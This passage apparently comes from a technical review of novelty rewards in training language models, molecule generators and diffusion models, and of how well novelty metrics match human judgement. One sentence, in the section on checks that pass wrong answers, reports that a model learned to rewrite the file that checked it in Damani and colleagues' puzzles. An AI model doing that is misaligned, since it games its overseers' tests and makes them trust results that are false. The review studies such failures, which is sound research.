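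They prove that this objective has exactly one optimum and that training reaches it from any starting point where every output has some probability. The proof assumes a finite set of outputs, bounded values, a positive entropy weight and a positive semidefinite kernel, which makes the penalty −Q concave. It also assumes that training adjusts every output's probability directly and in infinitely small steps. Training a language model changes shared weights in finite steps, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

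Nor does a unique optimum have to be a good one. Leaving out the KL penalty, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derive the odds of a particular wrong output against a particular correct one:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{wrong})}{\pi(\text{correct})}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1-2bs}{a}\right)$$

Here s is the correct solution's average similarity to the generator's outputs, with similarity to wrong outputs counted as zero. With a = 0.1 and no kernel penalty, a wrong output is 22,000 times less likely than a correct one. If 2bs rises to 0.5, it is only 148 times less likely, and at 1.2 it is 7 times more likely. They therefore advise keeping 2bs below 1.

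This is not enough to keep out noise, because the entropy term still rewards wrong outputs. The earlier rough count was 10^60 gibberish strings for every sensible 20-token line. At that ratio, gibberish would dominate the optimum unless the entropy weight a were below about 0.007, even with no kernel penalty. A gate on the kernel therefore also needs a KL penalty or a very small entropy weight.

The framework also offers an explanation for why GRPO loses correct methods, which conflicts with that of Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a model uses a common correct method 60 per cent of the time and a rare one 10 per cent. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that training raises both by the same percentage, so the ratio stays at six until chance differences between batches change it. In the model of Sinha and colleagues, the push on each method is proportional to its current probability, so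 the ratio grows even without chance differences. He and colleagues observed that rare proofs were neglected, which fits the second explanation better, although they suspect the optimizer rather than the objective.

### Rewording and padding

Checking the final answer cannot stop a model from earning a novelty bonus with superficial changes, as DARLING's word-based reward showed. ExTra's ablation also suggests this. Rewarding novelty in four-token sequences gave almost the same pass@1 as rewarding novelty in embeddings, but pass@16 was 5 points lower.

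Irrelevant text can also change an embedding. Hu, Jia and colleagues report that ExTra's solutions covered a wider region of embedding space than GRPO's, but they measured this with the same family of small embedding models that supplied the reward. The rise in pass@16 is better evidence, since adding irrelevant text would not by itself solve more problems.

Ranking by probability has a similar weakness. Each extra token lowers a proof's probability, so adding a needless but valid step can move the proof towards the rewarded, low-probability end of the ranking. Lean would still accept the proof.

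The most direct defence is a judge that compares strategies. Hu, Wang and colleagues instruct theirs to separate solutions only when their overall approaches are completely different, so two uses of the quadratic formula count as one method however much working each shows. They compared the model's correct solutions with methods collected from human sources on 20 AIME problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the trained model covered more human methods than the original on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, up from two before training. Because the baseline was the model before training, the comparison does not show how much ordinary GRPO would have achieved. Hu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can misgroup solutions whose methods overlap.

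### Checks that pass wrong answers

Faulty reasoning can reach the right number by luck, and its odd steps may earn it a larger bonus than a sound solution. If a model finds a trick that fools the checker, ExTra's memory will reduce the bonus as the trick becomes familiar, but the model will still receive the ordinary reward for a "correct" answer. In Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, a model learned to rewrite the file that checked it, which shows that such tricks can take over even without a novelty bonus.

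He and colleagues treat Lean as a perfect verifier, which removes most of this risk. But a program translated their training problems from ordinary language into Lean, and a bad translation could turn a hard problem into a trivial one. Lean would then correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Neither their experiments nor ExTra's ablations test how a rarity reward behaves with a checker that makes mistakes.

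Wrong answers can also earn a novelty bonus when rewards include partial credit. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO can reinforce failed answers when rewards have several levels. If three answers score 0 and a fourth scores 0.3 for a promising start, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 although it is wrong. ExTra adds its novelty bonus whenever the reward is above zero, so the fourth answer would get that too. ExTra's own experiments avoid this by scoring every answer as either right or wrong.

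### Problems with no correct answer

If every answer in a group is wrong, a bonus reserved for correct answers adds no reward and GRPO gives no update. Such groups are common on hard problems. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt fails all six attempts 94 per cent of the time. Rewarding novelty among wrong answers, as i-MENTOR does, would restore a signal but also reward gibberish.

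DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has groups with both right and wrong answers. In experiments by Hu, Jia and colleagues, DAPO generated about three times as many answers as GRPO, and its average pass@16 was only 63.6 per cent. ExTra's regeneration reuses the failed attempts instead. It cuts them into partial solutions, scores each by the model's average entropy when writing it, and smooths the scores across similar partial solutions. It then selects one with a low score, and the model continues from there in a later batch.

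The chance of solving a problem from scratch is the average of the chances from all possible beginnings, so some beginning must be at least as good as the average, but finding it is harder. Hu, Jia and colleagues tested 21 ways of ranking 600 partial solutions from 22 problems. Low entropy was the best predictor of later success, but the rank correlation between entropy and success was only −0.23.

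Regeneration by itself slightly lowered pass@16, probably because it kept returning to beginnings that the model already found predictable. Adding regeneration to the novelty bonus raised pass@16 by 2.6 points over the bonus alone. The bonus may have given regeneration a wider choice of beginnings, but regeneration still cannot help when the model never writes a useful first step.

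## Molecule generators: novelty where validity can be checked

A program can check whether a molecule obeys the basic rules of chemistry, such as how many bonds each atom can form. But a valid molecule may be useless, and a new one may be almost identical to a known one. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues demonstrated this in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019) with AddCarbon, a generator that learns nothing and just inserts one carbon atom into each molecule it takes from the training data.

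The trick is easy because many generators output molecules as text. In SMILES, the usual notation, letters stand for atoms, brackets mark branches and matching digits show where a ring closes. Most hydrogen atoms are left out, so ethanol is CCO, and adding one more C gives CCCO, which is propanol. Other generators produce a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, or a list of atoms with their positions in space.

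Benchmarks for these generators usually measure validity, uniqueness and novelty, as does *MERMAID*, a method for improving drug candidates. Validity is the share of strings that the chemistry program RDKit can read, uniqueness reflects how few of the valid molecules are duplicates, and novelty is the share of molecules missing from the training data. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper by Renz and colleagues, AddCarbon gets near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks that test how well a generator has learned its data. Adding one carbon makes a molecule new but leaves it very similar to the original.

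A generator can pass a novelty test by making the smallest possible edit to a known molecule, as well as by producing noise. A reward based only on whether a molecule is missing from the training data would score propanol as highly as a new class of antibiotic. Adding carbons can also raise a reward for familiarity. *Molecule auto-correction to facilitate molecular design* describes an algorithm that edits molecules to make them more familiar, and some versions grew long carbon chains because each addition contributed familiar features.

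### Steering a generator towards a property

To design a drug, a developer usually starts with a generator trained on known molecules and a program that scores some desired property from 0 to 1. The generator writes a molecule one symbol at a time and receives the score R at the end. The REINVENT method reduces the average of

$$\big(\log\pi_0(y)+\sigma R(y)-\log\pi(y)\big)^2$$

over the generator's outputs. If training succeeds completely, each molecule's probability is proportional to π0 times exp(σR), the same optimum as with a KL penalty of weight 1/σ. Gummesson Svensson, Tyrchan and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design*, start σ at 128. A molecule that scores 0.95 would then gain a factor of 600 over one that scores 0.90, so it is not surprising that such generators often get stuck on similar structures.

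This narrowing matters because the score is often another model's prediction. Renz and colleagues found that molecules optimized for one predictive model could score poorly on control models, even when those models were trained on similar data about the same target. *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation* attributes this failure to the predictive models and reports that using suitable ones removes the problem. Developers who aren't sure their model is suitable have good reason to want many different candidates.

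### Curiosity about a molecule's properties

In *Curiosity in exploring chemical space* (Thiede, Krenn and colleagues, 2020), agents built molecules without first training on existing ones. They wrote each molecule as a string of up to 35 symbols in SELFIES, a notation in which every string represents a valid molecule. Since predicting the next string would teach the agent nothing about chemistry, Thiede and colleagues trained a network to predict the property the agent was optimizing, and used the network's error as a bonus reward.

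They compared this bonus with a simpler one that penalised similarity to recent molecules. The table shows the best score an agent reached, averaged over three runs. Penalized logP favours molecules that dissolve in fat and seem easy to make. Celecoxib is an anti-inflammatory drug.

| Task | No bonus | Prediction error | Difference from recent molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-likeness | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.883 |
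| Penalized logP | 9.580 | 10.364 | 9.580 |
| Similarity to celecoxib | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.224 |

The prediction-error bonus did best on all three tasks, always at the largest weight tested. But its results are the best of at least 24 combinations of settings, whereas the agent without a bonus had none of these settings to tune, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

The logP task also shows that a high score can mean little. The highest-scoring molecule known for it was a chain of sulfur atoms. All the agents were getting stuck on a carbon chain, so Thiede and colleagues started every molecule with a sulfur atom, and two agents with a curiosity bonus then found the sulfur chain. The bonus helped them search, but the molecule they found exploited a weakness in the score. Thiede and colleagues used no filter for stability or ease of synthesis, and acknowledge that a chemist may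 find the resulting structures strange.

A validity check can't filter out worthless molecules written in SELFIES notation, because even a random SELFIES string passes it. Chadi (2024), in *Curiosity as a Self-Supervised Method to Improve Exploration*, defines curiosity by comparing each molecule with one from a copy of the generator, and reports a larger number of desirable molecules with more variety. This comparison still needs a separate score for desirability, because a molecule could differ from the copy's output just by being strange.

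### Limiting repeated scaffolds

Drug designers more often use a *diversity filter*, which Thomas Blaschke and colleagues introduced in 2020. The filter records high-scoring molecules and counts how many share a *scaffold*, the part of a molecule left after its side chains are removed. In the version that Gummesson Svensson and colleagues tested, a molecule counts as active if its predicted score is at least 0.5. Once the filter has recorded 25 active molecules with the same scaffold, any more with that scaffold receive zero reward.

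Softer versions lower the reward gradually. With 10 actives in memory, a linear version still gives 60 per cent of the score, while one that uses the hyperbolic tangent gives 21 per cent. These filters only reduce the reward, so they never give a worthless molecule a bonus for being unusual. Adding a carbon to a side chain doesn't get around them, because the scaffold stays the same. But inserting one between two rings creates a new scaffold, so AddCarbon's trick could still work there.

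The filter also does not apply to inactive molecules, so a generator can keep receiving a reward of 0.4 for a mediocre scaffold while receiving nothing for a good one that has reached its limit.

Gummesson Svensson and colleagues compared filters, novelty bonuses and combinations of the two. Only active molecules could earn a bonus, a restriction much like the correctness gates in mathematics. One bonus was surprisal computed from scaffold counts, and another was random network distillation, which exploring agents use to detect unfamiliar screens. The researchers rescaled both bonuses to run from 0 to 1 within each batch, so the most novel active molecule always got 1, as much as a perfect property score, even when the active molecules hardly differed.

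Each run generated 256,000 molecules, and there were 20 runs per method for each of three protein targets. The surprisal bonus, alone or with the tangent filter, produced the most scaffolds. This is weak evidence of wider exploration, because the bonus rewards scaffolds directly. A stricter measure, *diverse actives*, is the size of the largest set of actives in which every pair differs in structure by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random network distillation combined with the tangent filter was among the best on this measure for all three targets, although neither part rewards it directly.

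For JNK3, the hardest target, most methods found about 20 diverse actives and only this combination found more than 30. Methods that used a filter alone had average scores below 0.5, so much of what they generated was inactive. Adding a bonus helped, but perhaps not only by encouraging novelty. A bonus given only to actives also increases the reward for reaching the 0.5 threshold, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. For DRD2, an easier target, the combination found more than 4,000 diverse actives. All these molecules are active only according to a classifier's score, the kind of score Renz and colleagues warned about.

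### Spreading a diffusion model over plausible outputs

A developer could instead train a generator to produce all plausible outputs about equally often. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) do this in rounds in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*. In round k, the reward for each output x is its surprisal under the previous round's model, −log π_{k−1}(x), and a KL penalty of weight β keeps the new model near the previous one.

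That surprisal is hard to compute because a diffusion model does not readily give the probability of a finished output. But the model already estimates the *score function*, the direction in which a small change to an output would raise its log probability fastest. The surprisal reward rises fastest in the opposite direction, so the trainer can reverse the score function and use it to adjust the model without computing a probability.

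If a round of training succeeds completely, the result is the earlier optimum for a surprisal bonus, without the value term:

$$\pi_k(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}(x)^{\,1-1/\beta}$$

De Santi and colleagues prove that with β = 1, one round is enough to spread the outputs evenly over everything the original model can produce. They also prove that a longer series of imperfect rounds converges to the same result if the errors shrink fast enough. The KL penalty rules out anything the original model could never produce, but among the outputs it can produce, an even spread makes a rare mistake as likely as any single good output.

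Gentle training probably protects the outputs in practice. De Santi and colleagues gave the surprisal reward a weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. Three rounds of training, each carried out perfectly, would raise the original probabilities to the power 0.73, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of about 1.4.

The tests of the method covered a two-dimensional example and the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not molecules. For the prompt "A creative architecture", the images became less like the original model's after three rounds, while a score for matching the prompt fell from 22.3 to 19.9. In a separate two-round test, a measure of the effective number of different images rose from 1.53 to 1.70, then fell to 1.63. The training clearly changed the images, but there is little sign that it made them much more varied.

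*Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to other goals, such as raising the average score of only the best outputs. It also allows other penalties in place of KL, including the Wasserstein distance.

### Adding a check on validity

The model's probabilities are a poor guide to validity where it has seen few examples. De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data*, therefore add a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each output. They call a verifier weak if it never rejects a valid output but accepts some invalid ones, as most chemical checks do. Their method, Flow Expander, alternates between raising entropy, with a KL penalty when the verifier is weak, and training the model to satisfy the verifier. The entropy step uses the score function at every stage of generation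 but gives little weight to the last stage, where the score estimate becomes unstable.

In the main experiment, the starting model generated drug-like molecules in three dimensions. The verifier rejected a molecule if any two atoms were less than about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart. The full validity test also used RDKit's checks. Diversity is roughly the effective number of different shapes in a sample. In the tests of different settings, each sample had 5,000 molecules. The last two rows show the settings that produced the most diversity.

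| Training | Valid | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 476 |
| Flow Density Control | 66% | 508 |
| Flow Expander without the verifier step | 74% | 519 |
| Flow Expander | 82% | 529 |
| Without the verifier step, most diverse setting | 19% | 2,151 |
| Flow Expander, most diverse setting | 37% | 2,068 |

At moderate settings, Flow Expander improved both validity and diversity, but the gain in diversity is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its diversity, 466 to 629, includes the original model's 476. At the extreme settings, diversity more than quadrupled while most of the molecules became invalid, a collapse into noise that a program can measure. The confidence intervals for the share of valid molecules at these settings are very wide (2 to 40 per cent without the verifier step and 12 to 64 per cent with it), so it is unclear how much the verifier reduced the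 collapse.

The gains are also narrower than "new molecules" might suggest. Training adjusted only the part of the model that places atoms in space, and the diversity measure compares only the distances between atoms. For training, De Santi and colleagues replaced the strict distance rule with a smooth average over all pairs of atoms. A 30-atom molecule has 435 pairs, so one pair that is far too close barely lowers the average, while moving any two atoms apart raises it. None of the validity checks they list directly rejects a molecule because its bonded atoms are too far apart. Stretched molecules could therefore pass the verifier and add to the measured variety.

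### From valid to useful

A molecule also has to bind to its target, and someone has to be able to make it. *Sampling out-of-distribution chemical spaces via Bayesian flow* (2026) tests both by computer, using docking to estimate how strongly a molecule would bind to a protein and the program AiZynthFinder to search for a way to make it from simpler molecules. The generator often produced molecules with larger rings than its training data contained, and these molecules had better predicted binding. This may partly reflect their size, because docking programs tend to favour larger molecules.

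Across the five proteins, AiZynthFinder found synthesis routes for 21 to 62 per cent of the molecules written in SMILES, but for only 12 to 18 per cent of those written in SELFIES, the notation that guarantees validity. The comparison does not test a novelty reward, but it suggests that a developer who relies on SELFIES to keep out noise will also need to check whether the molecules can be made.

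The quick scores that developers often use to check synthesizability are incomplete. *Modular Framework for 3D Molecular Generation in Computational Chemistry Applications* (2026) found flaws in generated molecules that two standard scores do not penalise, including exposed boron atoms that would react with water. A novelty bonus that depended on these scores could still reward such molecules.

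## Whether measured novelty matches human judgement

Developers who reward novelty in writing measure it automatically and assume that readers would roughly agree with the scores. Several studies have tested that assumption, mostly on finished text.

### Unseen phrases and distant embeddings

An *n-gram* is a run of n words. The simplest measure of novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that never appear in a large collection of writing (a corpus). Saakyan, Kim and colleagues use a more graded measure in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025). For each word, their software finds the longest run of words immediately before it that also appears in the corpus, then calculates how often the word follows that run there. If the run is "the rain", which appears 1,000 times, and "fell" follows it 50 times, "fell" has a probability of 0.05. They measure an expression's novelty by its perplexity, which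 rises as these probabilities fall.

*LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares embeddings instead of wording. It defines an output's novelty as one minus its cosine similarity to the nearest text in the training corpus. ExTra applies the same calculation to its memory of earlier solutions.

The table applies a simple version of each measure to three invented lines. Each embedding has only three numbers, for weather, bureaucracy and arithmetic, and the corpus contains one text about each topic alone.

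| Line | Three-word runs missing from the corpus | Embedding | Distance from the nearest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rain falls on the roof | 0 of 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The rain audits the gutters | 3 of 3 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.2 |
| The rain sevens the gutters | 3 of 3 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.2 |

Both measures identify the cliché but can't distinguish the fresh line from the incoherent one. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and might distinguish them, but the measure would still reward distance whether or not the text makes sense.

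### Answers that a user would want

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, its accuracy was 79 per cent according to the main text and 71 per cent according to an appendix.

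The benchmark samples ten answers to each request and counts the distinct ones. It also calculates a utility score for an imagined user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p:

$$U=\frac{1-p}{1-p^{10}}\sum_{i\,\text{new}}p^{\,i-1}u_i$$

The sum counts only answers that differ from all earlier ones. The value of p is 0.8, and a reward model rates the quality $u_i$ from 1 to 10. Ten different poems of quality 8 score 8, while ten copies of one such poem score 1.79. Because the lowest rating is 1, ten different strings of gibberish would still score 1, slightly more than ten copies of a poem of quality 4.

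The number of distinct answers and the utility score can rank models very differently. Among 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, Llama-3.2-1B had the highest number of distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but its utility was only 2.81. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B had a utility of 2.87 with just 2.49 distinct answers. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility, 4.63, and averaged 5.66 distinct answers. No users rated these answers. The utility score relies on the classifier and the reward model instead, so errors in either one affect it.

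### One score for each feature of a story

A story can have a stale plot and an unusual setting, which a single novelty score would hide. *GENIE* (2026) therefore scores characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style separately. One language model writes questions about each feature, such as where the story takes place. Another model answers them for the story and for a population of 3,404 stories by 21 models. The story's novelty on a feature is the average difference between its answers and the population's. The researchers remove incoherent stories first, because these can get artificially high scores.

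To compare measures, they rewrote one feature of a story at a time, and separately paraphrased stories. A good measure of content should give a different score when the plot changes, but not when the story is only paraphrased. The table gives the average change in each score as an effect size, which is the change relative to the scores' spread.

| Change to the story | GENIE | Embedding distance | Creativity Index (based on n-grams) | NoveltyBench's classifier |
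|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| New setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| New perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.69 |

Paraphrasing raised the Creativity Index more than a new plot, setting or perspective did. A generator rewarded with this index could score well by rewording familiar stories, much as AddCarbon did by adding an atom to familiar molecules. NoveltyBench's classifier had the same weakness, though Zhang and colleagues trained it mainly for shorter answers. *GENIE* classes embedding distance as robust to paraphrase because the change passed a test of statistical equivalence, but paraphrasing still had twice the effect of a new plot.

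The comparison favours GENIE because the researchers edited the same features that it scores. Human annotators checked its components, including whether two answers really were similar, but these checks do not show that readers would find the high-scoring stories more novel.

The choice of measure can also affect whether a remedy seems to work. On NoveltyBench, three leading models could roughly match the variety of eight human writers when repeatedly asked for a different answer with their earlier ones in view. In GENIE, asking models for a story unlike their previous one raised no feature's average novelty by more than 0.03, compared with 0.14 for deliberately rewriting the setting. The tasks differ, since many of NoveltyBench's requests need only a short answer, but a developer who used only one benchmark could easily miss a result that the other would show.

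### What professional writers called creative

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether n-gram novelty matches the judgement of expert readers. They recruited 26 professional writers through leading US writing programmes and a freelancing site, and paid them about $100 for every ten passages they read. Half of the passages came from fiction in the *New Yorker*. Language models wrote the others from one-sentence summaries of the same stories. Most of the model-written passages came from two versions of OLMo, whose training data is public, so the researchers could count n-grams in the text the models had learned from.

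The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, made sense in context and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. The writers made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 expressions, and usually three of them read each passage.

In the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91 per cent of judgements were "not creative", and 79 per cent of the distinct expressions struck no writer as creative. One failure, from GPT-5, described morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". But a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer called creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary phrases and depends on its context for its effect.

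The 91 per cent figure makes the measure look worse than it is, because only 7 per cent of the writers' annotations called anything novel. If 7 per cent of expressions were creative, even a perfect measure would have a top quarter that was 72 per cent uncreative. The 91 per cent figure also seems to come from an enlarged set of about 15,700 judgements, in which any expression a writer could have highlighted but didn't counts as not novel. N-gram novelty still carries some information, since an increase of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative.

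The difference between human and machine writing probably matters more to a developer considering n-gram novelty as a reward. In the human passages, more novel wording was no less likely to make sense in context. In the passages by OLMo-2, the larger and newer of the two OLMo models, the odds of making sense fell by about 38 per cent with each standard deviation increase in novelty. The odds also fell for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, but with only five passages from each, this could be due to chance.

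A language model judge can help identify novel expressions but is worse at identifying nonsensical ones. Saakyan and colleagues asked models to find the expressions that the writers had marked, and scored them from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. GPT-5 scored about 41 for novel expressions, against 10 for random guessing, but only 13.5 for expressions that made no sense in context, against 2.3. A value gate depends on the weaker ability, since it has to catch the nonsense that a novelty bonus would otherwise reward.

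### Removing errors before measuring novelty

To exclude nonsense, Davydov and colleagues filtered the outputs of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small language models with public training data, before interpreting the scores. They kept only correct answers on school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. On rewriting tasks, they kept outputs that overlapped sufficiently with a reference text. They then divided each output's similarity to the corpus by the median similarity of a reference set, usually written by people, so a score below 1 means the output is more novel than the median of that set.

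Without the filter, a model could score as novel because it was often wrong. SmolLM2 models trained to follow instructions still scored as more novel than their base versions when the filter was applied, so mistakes are a less likely explanation for their higher scores. Karouzos and colleagues measured a loss of diversity after post-training, which doesn't contradict this result because diversity and novelty are different measures.

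The only direct comparison of scores with and without a coherence filter used open-ended text. Davydov and colleagues read 50 texts from each of four SmolLM2 models and removed the incoherent ones, between none and eight (16 per cent) per model. The scores shifted slightly and the trends held. This is reassuring for ordinary models, but it may not hold for a generator trained to maximise distance from the corpus, because almost all of its texts might be incoherent.

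The filter left 649 mathematics answers for one SmolLM2 model and 40 for another, so the two were not compared on the same problems. It also let through some wrong answers. One warned that swallowing gum can block the digestive system, whereas the reference answer was that gum passes through. This answer was scored as far more novel (0.51) than the base model's accurate reply that gum is harmless (4.88).

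One person read 149 pairs of answers and agreed with the measure about which was more novel or creative 83 per cent of the time. Each pair had one answer from a base model and one from its instruction-tuned version, so the reader may have just preferred the fuller, more conversational answers.

### Originality against usefulness

Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, asked people to rate novelty and value separately. Their method enlarges the model weights that matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise", without any training.

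The raters were 720 non-experts recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each saw ten unlabelled outputs in random order, five from one model and five from an altered version of it. Half of the raters scored unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick, for originality, surprise and utility on sliders from 0 to 100. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to allow for generous and harsh raters. They report ten ratings per output, but their counts of raters and outputs imply 7.5.

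Among the unaltered models' answers, utility correlated with originality at −0.49 and with surprise at −0.64. Originality therefore accounts for about 24 per cent of the variation in utility, and surprise for about 41 per cent (the squares of the correlations). Plenty of answers could therefore be both more original and more useful than average.

Altering the models raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but lowered utility. To see whether this trade-off was worthwhile, Schapiro and colleagues calculated a *hypervolume*, the volume of the three-dimensional space of ratings that the best answers cover. It was 15.2 per cent larger for the altered models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The method may only have traded utility for novelty, without improving the trade-off between them.

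They describe the trade-off as a prediction of Varshney's theorem, but a negative correlation among ordinary answers doesn't show that the models were anywhere near the theorem's limit. The correlation of −0.49 also shouldn't be applied to poetry. A use for a brick that nobody has thought of is quite likely to be impractical, but originality was almost unrelated to people's preferences among the poems that West and Potts tested.

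### When the measure becomes the reward

Most of these studies score text from models that were never trained on the measure, so they can show that a measure is already unreliable, as n-gram novelty is, but not that it will stay reliable once a generator is rewarded for it. Suppose a measure agrees with readers on 95 per cent of a model's lines. If the other 5 per cent include the highest scores, reinforcement learning will make those lines more common, and agreement with readers will fall.

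Developers can keep a measure out of the reward and use it only for testing. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, evaluates its trained models on 100 requests from NoveltyBench. Davydov and colleagues suggest also using their score as a reward for creative tasks. The reward would then need to include their correctness filter, but creative tasks rarely have a correct answer to check.

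The closest test here of what happens when models are pushed to score well on a novelty measure comes from *activation steering*, a comparison method in the CreativityNeuro experiments. It adds a fixed signal to a model's internal activity as it writes. The researchers derived this signal from the model's best and worst answers to a word test, which asks for ten unrelated nouns and scores the average embedding distance between the first seven valid ones. Steered models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on that test, matching CreativityNeuro. But human raters found no reliable improvement in the steered models' uses for objects or ideas for game-show challenges, whereas CreativityNeuro did improve originality ratings. The researchers had also chosen CreativityNeuro's settings by their word-test scores, so selecting for the measure did not always fail, but the two methods' equal scores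 did not predict the difference in human ratings.

A more direct experiment would reward a generator with one of these measures and have readers rate its unlabelled outputs at several points during training. Song and Elgammal ran a similar experiment with images of aliens, whose creativity ratings rose at first and then fell to zero. An equivalent study of stories or poems could show how far a developer can optimize a generator for a text measure before the measure's scores stop matching readers' ratings.
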